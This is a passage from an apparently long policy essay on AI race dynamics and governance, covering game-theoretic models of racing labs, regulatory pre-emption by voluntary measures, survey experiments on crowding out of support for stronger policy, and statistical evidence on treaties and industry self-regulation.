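*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) applies similar reasoning to two rival states. In the model, each state gradually learns more about a technology. In every period it can wait, deploy a safer version, or deploy a more capable version that is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. Better safety can raise the total risk at first by tempting states to deploy versions they would otherwise have avoided. Once the technology is safe enough, any further improvement lowers the risk. Hostile states reach that point sooner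 because they are more willing to deploy the dangerous versions anyway, but hostility never makes the race safer overall.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI labs and finds that they speed up when safety measures reduce risk, which offsets part of the reduction. Each lab divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. A catastrophe destroys every lab's business, while a lab that gets ahead has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, even though the labs raise their research share from 50% to 75%. Making safety research 25% more productive would lower the probability from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66% and about a quarter of the gain is lost.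 These figures are illustrative because Gan took the 75% from a scenario and set the strength of competition so that labs would spend half their compute on research.

### Pre-emption by voluntary measures

Firms that fear a law can do just enough voluntarily that the law's supporters no longer find it worth lobbying for. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modeled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). People who want a law have to spend time and money to get it, and they will do so only if the law would improve on the voluntary measures enough to justify the effort and expense.

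Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public, and lobbying for it would cost them 30. Firms would spend 60 complying with the law and 10 fighting it. The law would leave the public with a net gain of 70 and the firms with a loss of 70. If the firms voluntarily adopt measures worth 70 to the public, the law would add only 30, so lobbying for it would no longer bring a net gain. If those measures cost the firms 35, the firms save 35 and the public does as well as it would have with the law. Pre-empting the law can therefore raise welfare even though the measures are weaker, because neither side spends money on a political fight.

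The bargain depends on a credible threat. If lobbying cost 90, voluntary measures worth 10 would be enough to stop it. A weak voluntary measure may therefore be a sign that a law was already unlikely, rather than the reason none passed. The model also assumes that people judge the measures correctly. If a reassuring announcement satisfies them, firms can stop the lobbying with weaker measures. Experiments can test whether such announcements have this effect.

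The result is also less comforting when many of the people at risk cannot lobby, as is probably true of most potential victims of an AI catastrophe. Suppose the law would be worth a further 200 to foreigners and future generations, and the voluntary measures a further 140. The law would then produce a larger total net gain than the voluntary measures (200 against 175), but the firms could still pre-empt the law by satisfying the people who would have lobbied for it.

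### Promises that fall due later

A developer that promises to stop when its models become dangerous can win goodwill immediately, and perhaps lighter regulation, before it has to give anything up. It has to keep the promise when the models are most valuable and investors have spent the most. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the plan that looked best when the developer made it no longer looks best when the developer has to carry it out. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause.

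The table shows the choice that two developers, A and B, face when such a promise falls due. Each cell gives A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A continues | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

A and B would both be better off if both stopped. But whatever B does, A gains 2 by continuing. The same is true of B, so both continue and get 3. When they made the promise, they might have expected continuing alone to be worth only 5. Stopping would then have been the best response to a rival that stopped, so both could have made the promise sincerely.

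A binding rule changes these payoffs. If a breach carries a penalty of 5 and inspectors catch 80% of breaches, the expected penalty is 4. Continuing against a rival that stops is then worth 4 instead of 8, and stopping becomes the best choice whatever the rival does. Any expected penalty above 2 would be enough. The penalty would have to exceed 10 if inspectors caught only 20% of breaches, and no penalty would work if they caught none.

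Verification can help even without penalties. In the earlier version, where continuing alone is worth 5, A prefers to stop only if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will stop too. Evidence that B is keeping its word could make A that sure.

Some AI executives have described their own position in roughly these terms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. By November he no longer wanted a pause.

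*Racing to Ruin* models two firms developing a technology that becomes more dangerous as it advances. A firm that stops cannot restart. When the risk is high relative to the profit from continuing, each firm wants to stop only if its rival does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until disaster, because a firm that stops first falls too far behind before its rival responds. A firm that thinks its rival will probably never stop also has little reason to stop first. Moderately better monitoring can backfire, because each firm may be tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

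*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again, and finds that they can sometimes keep to a safe pace without any law. Each firm holds back because cheating would restart the race. Cooperation is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal models until they deploy them. At intermediate levels of risk, it survives only if the delay before deployment is short enough. A rule requiring developers to disclose internal capabilities, though only a risk-reduction measure, could therefore make a later limit easier to sustain.

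This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous, but in their model teams choose a safety level once and cannot respond to one another. A team can then use information only to judge how much it needs to cut corners. When firms can respond to one another, they can also use information to reward restraint and punish cheating.

### Whether a race makes restraint irrational

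Those who favor racing argue that if a rival will continue anyway, stopping only gives it the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) rejects three premises behind the claim that countries should give up safety rules to win: that a lead in AI lasts, that the rules slow development a lot, and that a faster country is a safer one. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

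If leads vanish in months, that is good evidence against sacrificing safety for a permanent lead. But a country that stopped would also lose its lead in months, so the figure does less to support a unilateral halt. Abiri's case against the second premise is weaker. He cites companies that say well-designed rules streamlined their work, but acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, firms that invest heavily in reducing risk, for example by delaying releases for more testing, may lose ground to less cautious competitors.

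In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a country that races might be overtaken, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI it builds. The last danger changes the payoffs most, because a country that loses control gains nothing from finishing first. They also think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American rush to build it first could prompt China to start racing. But an American government that fears Chinese dominance may not want to rely on this reading of China's intentions.

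The trailing state may also become more dangerous. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a hostile state fairly close behind the leader may cut corners because it has no other way to win. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the same tendency among people choosing between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, though governments may behave differently.

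*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives more exact conditions for restraint. In its model, safety research advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of the fastest possible development speed. Risk begins only when the most advanced system gets ahead of safety research, and in the simplest case the hazard is constant from then on. At full speed, a firm's development raises its own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. Suppose two firms start level, with safety research just keeping up. They cannot sustain a safe pace if the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), and always racing is no longer an equilibrium if it is above (1 − g)α. Between the two cutoffs, either racing or keeping to the safe pace can persist, and the firms may get stuck in a race that both would prefer to avoid.

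With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research advances at nine-tenths of the maximum speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. But a measure that only makes it less dangerous to outrun safety research makes restraint harder to sustain. At g = 0.5 and a hazard of 1.2, the firms can keep to a pace that carries no risk. If a safeguard cuts the hazard to 0.3, they can no longer sustain that pace, and if they race from then on, disaster is eventually certain. The model assumes that both firms know the hazard, but real developers have to guess it, and those who guess too low will see restraint as irrational.

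The firms in this model and the labs in Gan's care only about their own profits. In Gan's model, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.083. Under a common rule that maximizes the labs' joint profits, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. Most of the difference comes from the commercial prize, and the rest from each lab ignoring the harm it may do to the others.

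If one of the three labs cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% of compute to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Restraint by one lab is therefore useful in this model, but that lab gives up a great deal. The common rule is also close to a halt, since it allows only 0.06% of compute for capability research. Gan calculates that a common rule limited to delaying the labs by at most a year would lower the risk only to 47%.

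## Experiments and surveys: whether a weaker measure lowers support for a stronger one

In the pre-emption model, firms avoid a strict law by doing enough voluntarily that its supporters stop pushing for it. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this in experiments with voters, activists and government officials, recruiting the activists with help from Audubon, a bird conservation group. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined.

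A voluntary AI scheme that covered every developer would probably protect the public better than one that covered only some, but it would also be more likely to pre-empt a law. Six companies signed the White House Accord, so campaigners can still point to developers outside it as a reason for a law.

Pre-emption does harm only if the law it prevents would have protected people better than the voluntary measure does. The clearest tests therefore use a weaker measure that achieves much less than the stronger one.

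### A green default and a carbon tax

In six experiments published in 2019, the weaker measure was a nudge, a policy that steers people's choices without forbidding any of them. The nudge would have power companies enroll customers in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The stronger measure was a carbon tax of $40 a ton, which would cut emissions by much more.

In the first experiment, 201 people recruited online read about both policies and imagined that they were policymakers. Half could adopt the tax or do nothing, and 70% of that group adopted the tax. The other half could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and only 55% adopted the tax.

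The table shows support for the carbon tax in the main comparisons. In the last three rows, one group decided on the tax before hearing about the nudge, and the other group decided on the nudge first.

| Respondents | Nudge | Tax alone or first | Nudge available or first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 people online | Green energy | 70% | 55% |
| 401 people online | Green energy | 72% | 63% |
| 399 people online, costs of the tax stressed | Green energy | 46% | 38% |
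| 402 people online, costs of the tax stressed | Green energy | 45% | 26% |
| 400 people online, costs of the tax stressed | Retirement saving | 44% | 44% |
| 409 people online | Green energy | 61% | 43% |
| 321 graduates of a public policy school | Green energy | 76% | 59% |
| 379 people online | Green energy | 70% | 60% |

Support fell by 8 to 19 percentage points whenever the nudge concerned energy. Some of these results are weak on their own. For example, the drop from 72% to 63% falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. But that experiment had about 200 people in each group, and it would have needed about 470 to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size. When the researchers pooled their environmental experiments, they estimated an effect of 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.37), which is fairly small by the conventions of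 psychology but clearly above zero.

The retirement nudge, which would enroll workers in a pension plan by default, tested another explanation, that people simply dislike adopting two policies at once. If so, any second policy should have reduced support for the tax, but the retirement nudge did not. Deciding on the nudge first did, however, lower support for a larger Social Security program from 59% to 41%. A weaker measure seems to lower support for a stronger one only when both address the same problem.

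Deciding on the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge, which was about 86% whatever the order. This gives supporters of a limit some reason to propose it before the easier safety measures. Proposing both at the same time is less promising, because 45% of people who considered the two policies together supported the tax, about the same as the 43% among those who decided on the nudge first.

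Expertise did little to prevent the effect. Of the 641 policy school graduates who completed the survey, 54% said they had worked in a role that influenced public policy, and the effect appeared among them too. Only about one in seven of the graduates whom the researchers contacted finished the survey, so those who did may not be typical of people who work on policy.

### When the effect disappears

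Respondents tended to overrate the nudge. In the first experiment they judged it about as effective as the tax, and the policy school graduates judged it slightly more effective. The researchers think this happens because a painless policy gives people false hope of solving a problem without paying much for it.

They tested this explanation in their last experiment. When people decided on the nudge first, 60% then supported the tax. The figure was 72% when the researchers also told people that the nudge would have only a small effect and that most emissions came from other sources. That is about the same as the 70% among people who decided on the tax first. Support for the nudge itself stayed at about 80%. This is encouraging for anyone who wants both measures, because being candid about the nudge's limits restored support for the tax.

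Telling people that the government could use the carbon tax revenue to cut other taxes also raised support, to 73%. This result is harder to interpret because the offer makes the tax more attractive with or without a nudge, and the experiment had no group that heard the offer without the nudge. The offer may have raised support without reducing crowding out, the researchers' name for the nudge's effect on support.

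The same remedy would be harder to apply to AI. Economists can say with some confidence that a green default cuts emissions much less than a carbon tax, but nobody can say how much of the risk from frontier models a given safety framework removes. Anyone describing the framework honestly would have to say that the remaining risk is unknown, and people might respond by demanding a halt or by assuming that the framework is good enough.

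### Feeling that enough has been done

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan ran a national campaign to save electricity. About four years later, Seth Werfel, a Stanford graduate student, surveyed about 12,000 people there. Half of them ticked off the energy-saving steps they had taken during the campaign. According to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*, the others read either a description of the campaign without a checklist or nothing about it.

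People who filled in a checklist of energy-saving steps were about 13% less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, according to Stanford University's *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (2017). They were also more likely to say that individual action mattered more than government action. Werfel concluded that the checklist made people feel they had done enough. His article, *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), covers more than 14,000 participants and reports a larger effect among those who had taken more steps. This larger effect is weaker evidence than the main result, because people who save a lot of energy may differ from others in many ways.

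In one follow-up survey, a checklist with a single, very easy step made no difference to support for the tax, which fits the idea that people have to feel they have made real progress before their support falls. But in another, people who ticked a box saying that recycling was important were 15% less likely to support the tax, and the effect was largest among those who said they cared most about the environment. A feeling of having done enough cannot easily explain this result, because agreeing that recycling is important isn't progress. Werfel also tested whether feeling morally good about themselves made people oppose government action, and got no clear answer.

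Everyone in the main survey had lived through the same energy-saving campaign, and the checklist only reminded some of them what they had done. The experiment therefore measured the effect of the reminder rather than the effect of saving energy. If reminders work the same way for AI, a signing ceremony might reduce support for a law more than the companies' safety measures themselves do.

A survey in New Zealand had a similar result with a smaller prompt. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes an experiment with 1,846 owners of lifestyle blocks (small rural properties). Some of them first read about the importance of individual action to save energy and reduce waste. Reading this lowered their support for climate policy, such as higher fuel prices, but was less likely to lower their support for pest control to protect wildlife. The full paper, *Priming for individual energy efficiency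 action crowds out support* (2022), notes that the lower support for climate policy matters because national policy can often cut emissions more than household measures can.

### Results that point the other way

Raimi (2021) reviewed this research in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* and found that the effects are often small and not inevitable. Raimi recommends, among other things, presenting each action as a step toward the larger goal of limiting climate change. Governments could similarly call a safety measure interim and say what should follow it, although the label may do little if no one is working on the next step.

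In two studies of corporate practices and legislation, researchers found that announced changes in company practice can also raise public support for legislation, though the effect depended on people's politics. They were testing whether voluntary action makes a law seem unnecessary or alerts people to a problem that needs one.

This result and the seemingly opposite one from Malhotra and colleagues could easily both be right, because the laws were different. The two studies were about legislation that would require the same practices the companies had announced, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about regulation much stricter than the voluntary programs. A voluntary measure may make it easier to pass a law with the same content and harder to pass a stronger one. For AI, the White House Accord might then help Congress to require audits while making a halt less likely.

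Solar geoengineering is the best-known case in climate policy of a measure that people fear will replace a better one. It would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space, without removing the carbon dioxide that causes the warming. In the economic model of *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), lower temperatures reduce the optimal carbon tax, which raises emissions and slows the move to clean energy. The tax falls even if everyone understands what geoengineering does, because each ton of carbon does less harm while the cooling lasts.

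The model also gives a reason to doubt that geoengineering would buy time, because lower carbon and energy prices weaken the incentive to invent cleaner technology. Ending the cooling safely would require removing both the carbon already in the air and new emissions as they occur, and cheap removal would itself encourage more emissions. A measure that everyone meant to be temporary can therefore become hard to withdraw.

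Survey experiments give this fear less support than the model does. In several of them, people who learned about solar geoengineering were at least as willing to cut emissions as people who did not. Perhaps they reasoned that if scientists are considering something so drastic, climate change must be serious. A green default is cheap, pleasant, and unlikely to alarm anyone. If this explanation is right, frightening safety measures would reduce support for stronger ones less than reassuring measures would. But these experiments test only how people respond to hearing about geoengineering, while the model is about what happens once governments use it and temperatures fall, which no survey can test.

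Strict measures can provoke resistance too. In a representative survey of 3,306 Germans, *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design* found that enforced lifestyle restrictions would trigger strong negative responses because people feel they limit freedom, even among people who would adopt the same lifestyles voluntarily. Campaigners who skip the weaker measures and demand a ban may therefore lose the support of some people who agree with their aims. This risk probably matters less for a halt on training frontier models, which would directly restrict only a few companies.

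### From survey answers to laws

A drop of 8 to 19 points in support may or may not change what a government does. In the earlier illustration where the danger doubled every year, the weaker measure did more harm than good only if it cut the chance of a freeze from 80% to below 40%. If each point of lost support lowered that chance by one point, the drops in these experiments would be much too small to do that.

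In a referendum, a fall in support changes the result only if it takes the measure below a majority. A fall from 70% to 55% would change nothing, while a fall from 61% to 43% would defeat the tax. The effect of a weaker measure therefore depends a lot on how close the vote on the stronger one would otherwise be. Most laws never go to a referendum, and legislators listen to donors, party leaders and lobbyists as well as voters. The officials in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues were closer to real decisions than the voters were, but they too were answering questions rather than passing laws.

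Another difference is that participants in the online nudge experiments saw both policies within about five minutes, while a government might adopt a safety measure years before it considers a limit. By then the public may have forgotten the measure or watched it fail. A visible failure could easily increase support for a limit.

Companies and states also act strategically, which survey respondents have no reason to do. A company that has signed a voluntary pledge might point to it when lobbying against a law, or might support the law so that its rivals bear the same costs. Activists can respond as well. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models them as keeping up boycotts to make public regulation more likely. A state deciding whether to join a treaty has to consider what its rivals will do, and its government may want the treaty even when most citizens have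 no opinion about it. These experiments are therefore good evidence that weaker measures can reduce individuals' demand for stronger ones, but much poorer evidence about whether a hotline delays disarmament.

### Asking about AI

None of these experiments concerned AI, but the same design would work. Researchers could ask one group whether the government should halt the training of new frontier models. A second group could choose safety rules, a halt, both or neither. A third could get the same choices after reading what is known about how much risk the rules would leave. A fourth could be offered a halt alongside a law against fake AI-generated images, which would serve the same purpose as the retirement nudge. If support for a halt fell in that group too, almost any AI law might have the same effect.

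Experiments should also vary the details of both measures. Survey experiments on the Paris climate agreement varied how much the US had committed to do, then asked Americans about policies with different effects on emissions and different costs to households. An AI version could compare a voluntary accord with binding rules, and a six-month halt with a ten-year one. The voluntary accord might erode less support for a stronger measure because people trust it less, or it might do the most harm because it reassures people just as much while protecting them less.

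The wording of a question can affect support more than the presence of a weaker measure. In the nudge study, support for the carbon tax alone fell from 72% to 46% when the wording stressed that the tax would raise the price of transportation, heating and other goods. This 26-point drop was larger than any that the nudge caused. A poll that asks about an AI pause without mentioning its costs is likely to overstate the support the pause would have after a few months of public argument, while a poll that lists the costs but omits the dangers would understate it.

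The word "pause" is also less specific than a tax of $40 a ton. It could mean Anthropic's two-month delay or the ten-year stop that Fithian and Holliday propose. Respondents may not know whether they could keep using existing models or whether China would stop too. People who expect to wait a year and people who think AI will never be safe would both support stopping "until AI is safe", so a large majority could support it without most of them agreeing on any one policy.

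Polls that find majorities for both safety rules and a pause cannot show whether the rules reduce support for the pause. In the first nudge experiment, 77% supported the nudge and 55% supported the carbon tax when both were available. Support for the tax was 15 points higher in a separate group that was not offered the nudge. Without that comparison group, the results would have shown only majority support for both policies.

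## Statistical studies: whether binding rules outperform voluntary ones

States and companies tend to join agreements they already meant to keep, so comparing members with non-members can make an agreement appear to cause good behavior that would have happened anyway.

Suppose a treaty bans a weapon but changes nobody's behavior. Of 100 states, 80 have little interest in the weapon and a 2% chance of trying to build it, while the other 20 have a 40% chance. If 76 of the uninterested states join and only 4 of the interested ones do, about 4% of members will try to build the weapon, compared with 32% of non-members, so the treaty would seem to have cut the risk by seven-eighths.

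Selection can also make an agreement look worse than it is. If companies with poor records join a safety program for the good publicity, a simple comparison would suggest that the program makes companies worse.

Researchers have two partial remedies. They can compare members with non-members of similar size, wealth and history, but this fails if the important difference can't be observed, such as a government's private intentions. They can also compare each member with itself before and after it joined. This removes the effect of any difference that stays constant, but if a government signs because it has just changed its mind, the treaty will still appear to have caused the change.

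In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) conceded to a critic that selection bias is a very real problem in estimating the effects of treaties, but still argued that treaties constrain states. Both can be true, because a treaty can attract mostly willing states and then keep them to their commitments when complying becomes inconvenient.

### What treaties changed

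The broadest evidence comes from Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched about 24,000 records, found 224 quantitative studies, and pooled the 82 that reported their results in enough detail. Their analysis covered 53 treaties. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, study co-author Mathieu Poirier reports that trade and finance treaties consistently had positive effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no significant effect in the intended direction.

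This is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, explain that the team converted every result into a Z-statistic to compare very different outcomes. A Z-statistic is normally an estimated effect divided by its standard error, so it depends on both the size of the effect and how precisely researchers measured it. Trade economists can detect even modest effects easily because they can study flows between thousands of pairs of countries, but a treaty that prevented one war might have almost no statistically detectable effect.

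Some treaties even seemed to do harm. Child labor rose with membership in the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child but fell with membership in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them. But almost every country has ratified the children's convention, which leaves hardly any non-members for comparison, so the estimates must depend heavily on when each country joined.

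Hoffman and colleagues also compared four features of treaties. Transparency mechanisms require states to share information, oversight mechanisms monitor states, and complaint mechanisms provide a way to raise grievances. Enforcement mechanisms allow a court, committee or other authority to impose a specific penalty, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Of the four, only enforcement mechanisms were associated with larger effects in treaties outside trade and finance. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement mechanisms.

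The enforcement result is based on very few treaties. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did two of the five environmental treaties and none of the other 28. The apparent benefit of enforcement outside trade therefore comes from two environmental treaties, and could easily be due to something else about them. No security treaty in the sample had enforcement mechanisms, so applying the result to arms control or AI is an extrapolation, though perhaps a reasonable one.

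The published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, included a plan to compare enforcement mechanisms, so the researchers did not pick out this feature after seeing the results. But they tested four features, and even if none mattered, there would be about a 19% chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level, assuming independent tests. Including penalties in a treaty also doesn't guarantee success. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had an enforcement system, but Down To Earth lists it among the treaties that did less well than those on trade and finance.

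Researchers measured larger effects at signing than at ratification or later. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may change how governments act, through public attention and contact with other states. Selection could also produce this pattern, because a government that has already decided to change course may sign a treaty to announce it.

Negotiations among fewer states also seemed to produce more effective treaties. Large groups may weaken a text until everyone can accept it, but small groups are also more likely to consist of states that already agree. An AI treaty among the few states that train frontier models would have the advantage of a small group, but those states might not already agree.

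### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is probably the most studied security treaty. Its members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and all members promise to pursue negotiations on disarmament. In 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu summarized the statistical research on the first promise. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of the 13 studies they listed found less proliferation among members, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

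A count of six against seven is little guide to the size of the effect. Only about ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, so a study could easily miss a real reduction. Selection may also have exaggerated the effect in the studies that found less proliferation, since the states that joined the treaty may never have wanted the weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out of the treaty and built them. Perhaps they built them because they were free to, but more likely they stayed out to keep the option.

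CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* gives two arguments for the treaty that draw on Fuhrmann and Lupu. Membership makes it easier for states to learn what others are doing, which makes cheating riskier, and domestic politics helps keep governments compliant. It also discusses whether the treaty's effect is "fundamentally unidentified", meaning that no analysis of the available data could separate it from other causes. One reason it might be is that the treaty may also affect states that never joined. If a state outside the treaty feels safer because inspectors are checking its neighbors, it has less reason to build a bomb. The treaty would then reduce proliferation among members and non-members alike, and a comparison between them would miss much of the benefit.

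The same article notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, and that only North Korea has withdrawn. This is a good record, but it depends partly on how one counts. North Korea tested its first weapon after announcing its withdrawal, so it doesn't count as a member that built one. A government worried about proliferation would presumably count it as a failure.

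### A voluntary program without penalties

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program provides much better data on a voluntary measure. The main American trade association for chemical manufacturers created it in 1989, a few years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress. In principle, a company could meet the pollution code by using less office paper. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had expelled nobody for falling short.

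In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared the program's members with the rest of the industry from 1987 to 1996. They used reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. By 1996 the program had 160 members, which owned about a third of the facilities.

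Dirtier companies were more likely to join the program, as were large companies and those with well-known names. Comparing members' pollution levels with non-members' would therefore have made the program look harmful. King and Lenox instead compared how quickly companies improved, allowing for how dirty each already was, and found that members improved more slowly than non-members.

When King and Lenox compared companies and facilities only with themselves over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But this test relies only on the few companies that joined or left after the program began, so it provides little evidence about the original members. King and Lenox are cautious about claiming that the program slowed improvement, but more confident that it did not speed it up.

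The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same period. The association could have truthfully advertised its members' progress, but that wouldn't have shown that the program caused any of it. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at roughly the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, the program did some good by pushing non-members to improve, but that improvement makes the program look less effective when members are compared with non-members.

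Alternatively, members may have reported their emissions more carefully at the start. They would then have looked dirtier than they were and had fewer easy reductions left to make. The before-and-after comparison should remove such a constant reporting error, and it also showed no benefit.

### Outside checks

The association later tightened the program by replacing the codes with a new management system and adding a mandatory security program with third-party verification, according to the industry's response in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping the program achieve its promise.

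This shows that evidence of failure can lead to stricter rules, which is some support for treating a weak program as a stepping stone. It doesn't show that outside certification reduced pollution. Testing that would require a comparison like King and Lenox's for the later years. The comparison would also have to account for companies that quit because they expected to fail an audit, since their departure would improve the members' average without making any plant cleaner.

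King concludes from his research on self-regulation that effective programs rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists the problems these features have to solve. Bad performers may join to hide their records (adverse selection), members may stop trying once they have joined (moral hazard), and companies may benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it (free riding).

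However, successful programs may have other advantages. Jennifer Nash finds that trade associations adopt environmental codes in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe. Those industries probably also face the strongest pressure to improve, so that pressure could produce both the code and the improvement.

The American nuclear power industry shows how private checks and public penalties can work together. King and Lenox cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who judged the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice passed its assessment of a member to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The institute also had fewer companies to supervise than the chemical association, and regulation had reduced competition among them. One successful case can't show which of these differences mattered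 most.

### Legal form, enforcement, checking and strictness

None of these studies compares a binding rule with a voluntary one that has the same requirements, so they can't show that binding rules outperform voluntary ones. The treaty studies estimate the effect of joining a treaty, and King and Lenox estimate the effect of joining a voluntary program. Treaties without enforcement had weak results, and many of them were hardly binding because there was no penalty for a breach. This suggests that legal form has little effect by itself.

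Enforcement has the most statistical support, though that support is thin. The evidence on outside checking is harder to interpret, because Poirier and Hoffman found no benefit from oversight or transparency outside trade and finance, while King and Lenox recommend checks by informed outsiders. Both could be right, because better detection may achieve little when cheating carries no penalty. Only two of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had enforcement mechanisms, so the null result for oversight mostly reflects oversight without penalties. Inspections might matter a lot in a treaty that also had enforcement.

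The studies provide even less evidence on strictness, and compliance rates are a poor guide to it. Suppose emissions would fall by 10% without any agreement. A treaty that requires an 8% cut will have perfect compliance and no effect. If a stricter treaty requires a 30% cut and every member cuts 20%, all of them will have broken it, but emissions will have fallen by twice as much as they would have without it. Responsible Care required no particular reduction, so even an honest auditor could have certified a company that had barely cut its pollution. AI safety frameworks have a similar weakness when companies set their own thresholds, and outside compliance audits alone would not fix it.

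### From pollution and trade to rare catastrophes

Catastrophes are too rare for most of these methods. If a rule halved a 1% annual chance of an accident, researchers would need about 4,700 yearly observations with the rule and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. That is feasible for factories, since King and Lenox had more than 22,000 yearly observations of chemical facilities, but for a global catastrophe there is only one observation a year.

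Researchers therefore have to measure something more common and hope that it rises and falls with the risk of catastrophe. In their study of Responsible Care, King and Lenox set accidents aside because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a company's performance, although the accident at Bhopal was a large part of why the program existed. A company could cut its routine emissions and still neglect the valves and alarms that prevent an explosion, or do the reverse. The finding that Responsible Care did not speed up cuts in emissions is only weak evidence about whether it prevented disasters.

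Average effects can also mislead when one participant can cause the whole disaster. Suppose 19 developers each have a 1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe and a twentieth has a 5% chance. If a rule cuts the risk from each of the 19 by 90% but the twentieth ignores it, a study of only the 19 would show a 90% reduction. The total annual risk would fall from about 21% to 7%, which is a large but smaller reduction, and the twentieth developer would account for most of the remaining risk.

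The success of trade treaties may be the hardest result to transfer to other fields. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that trade agreements rest on reciprocity, because states exchange concessions and can bring claims against a member that breaks its commitments. Human rights treaties lack this mechanism because, as *Experimentally Testing Effectiveness Human Rights Treaties* points out, a state can't correct another's abuses by violating the rights of its own citizens.

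A limit on dangerous technology falls somewhere between the two. The threat to restart an AI race might deter cheating, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but carrying it out would increase the danger the treaty was meant to reduce. Retaliation would also come too late if the first violation caused a catastrophe, so inspectors would have to find violations while an AI system was still in training.

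## Nuclear weapons: what states and scholars argue about risk reduction and disarmament

Statistics provide little evidence about which nuclear policies prevent disaster, so people who disagree about those policies mostly argue from how they expect governments to behave. Two books published in 1961 argued for reducing the danger of nuclear weapons whether or not the weapons were abolished, and supporters of disarmament have disputed that argument ever since.

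### Managing the arms race or ending it

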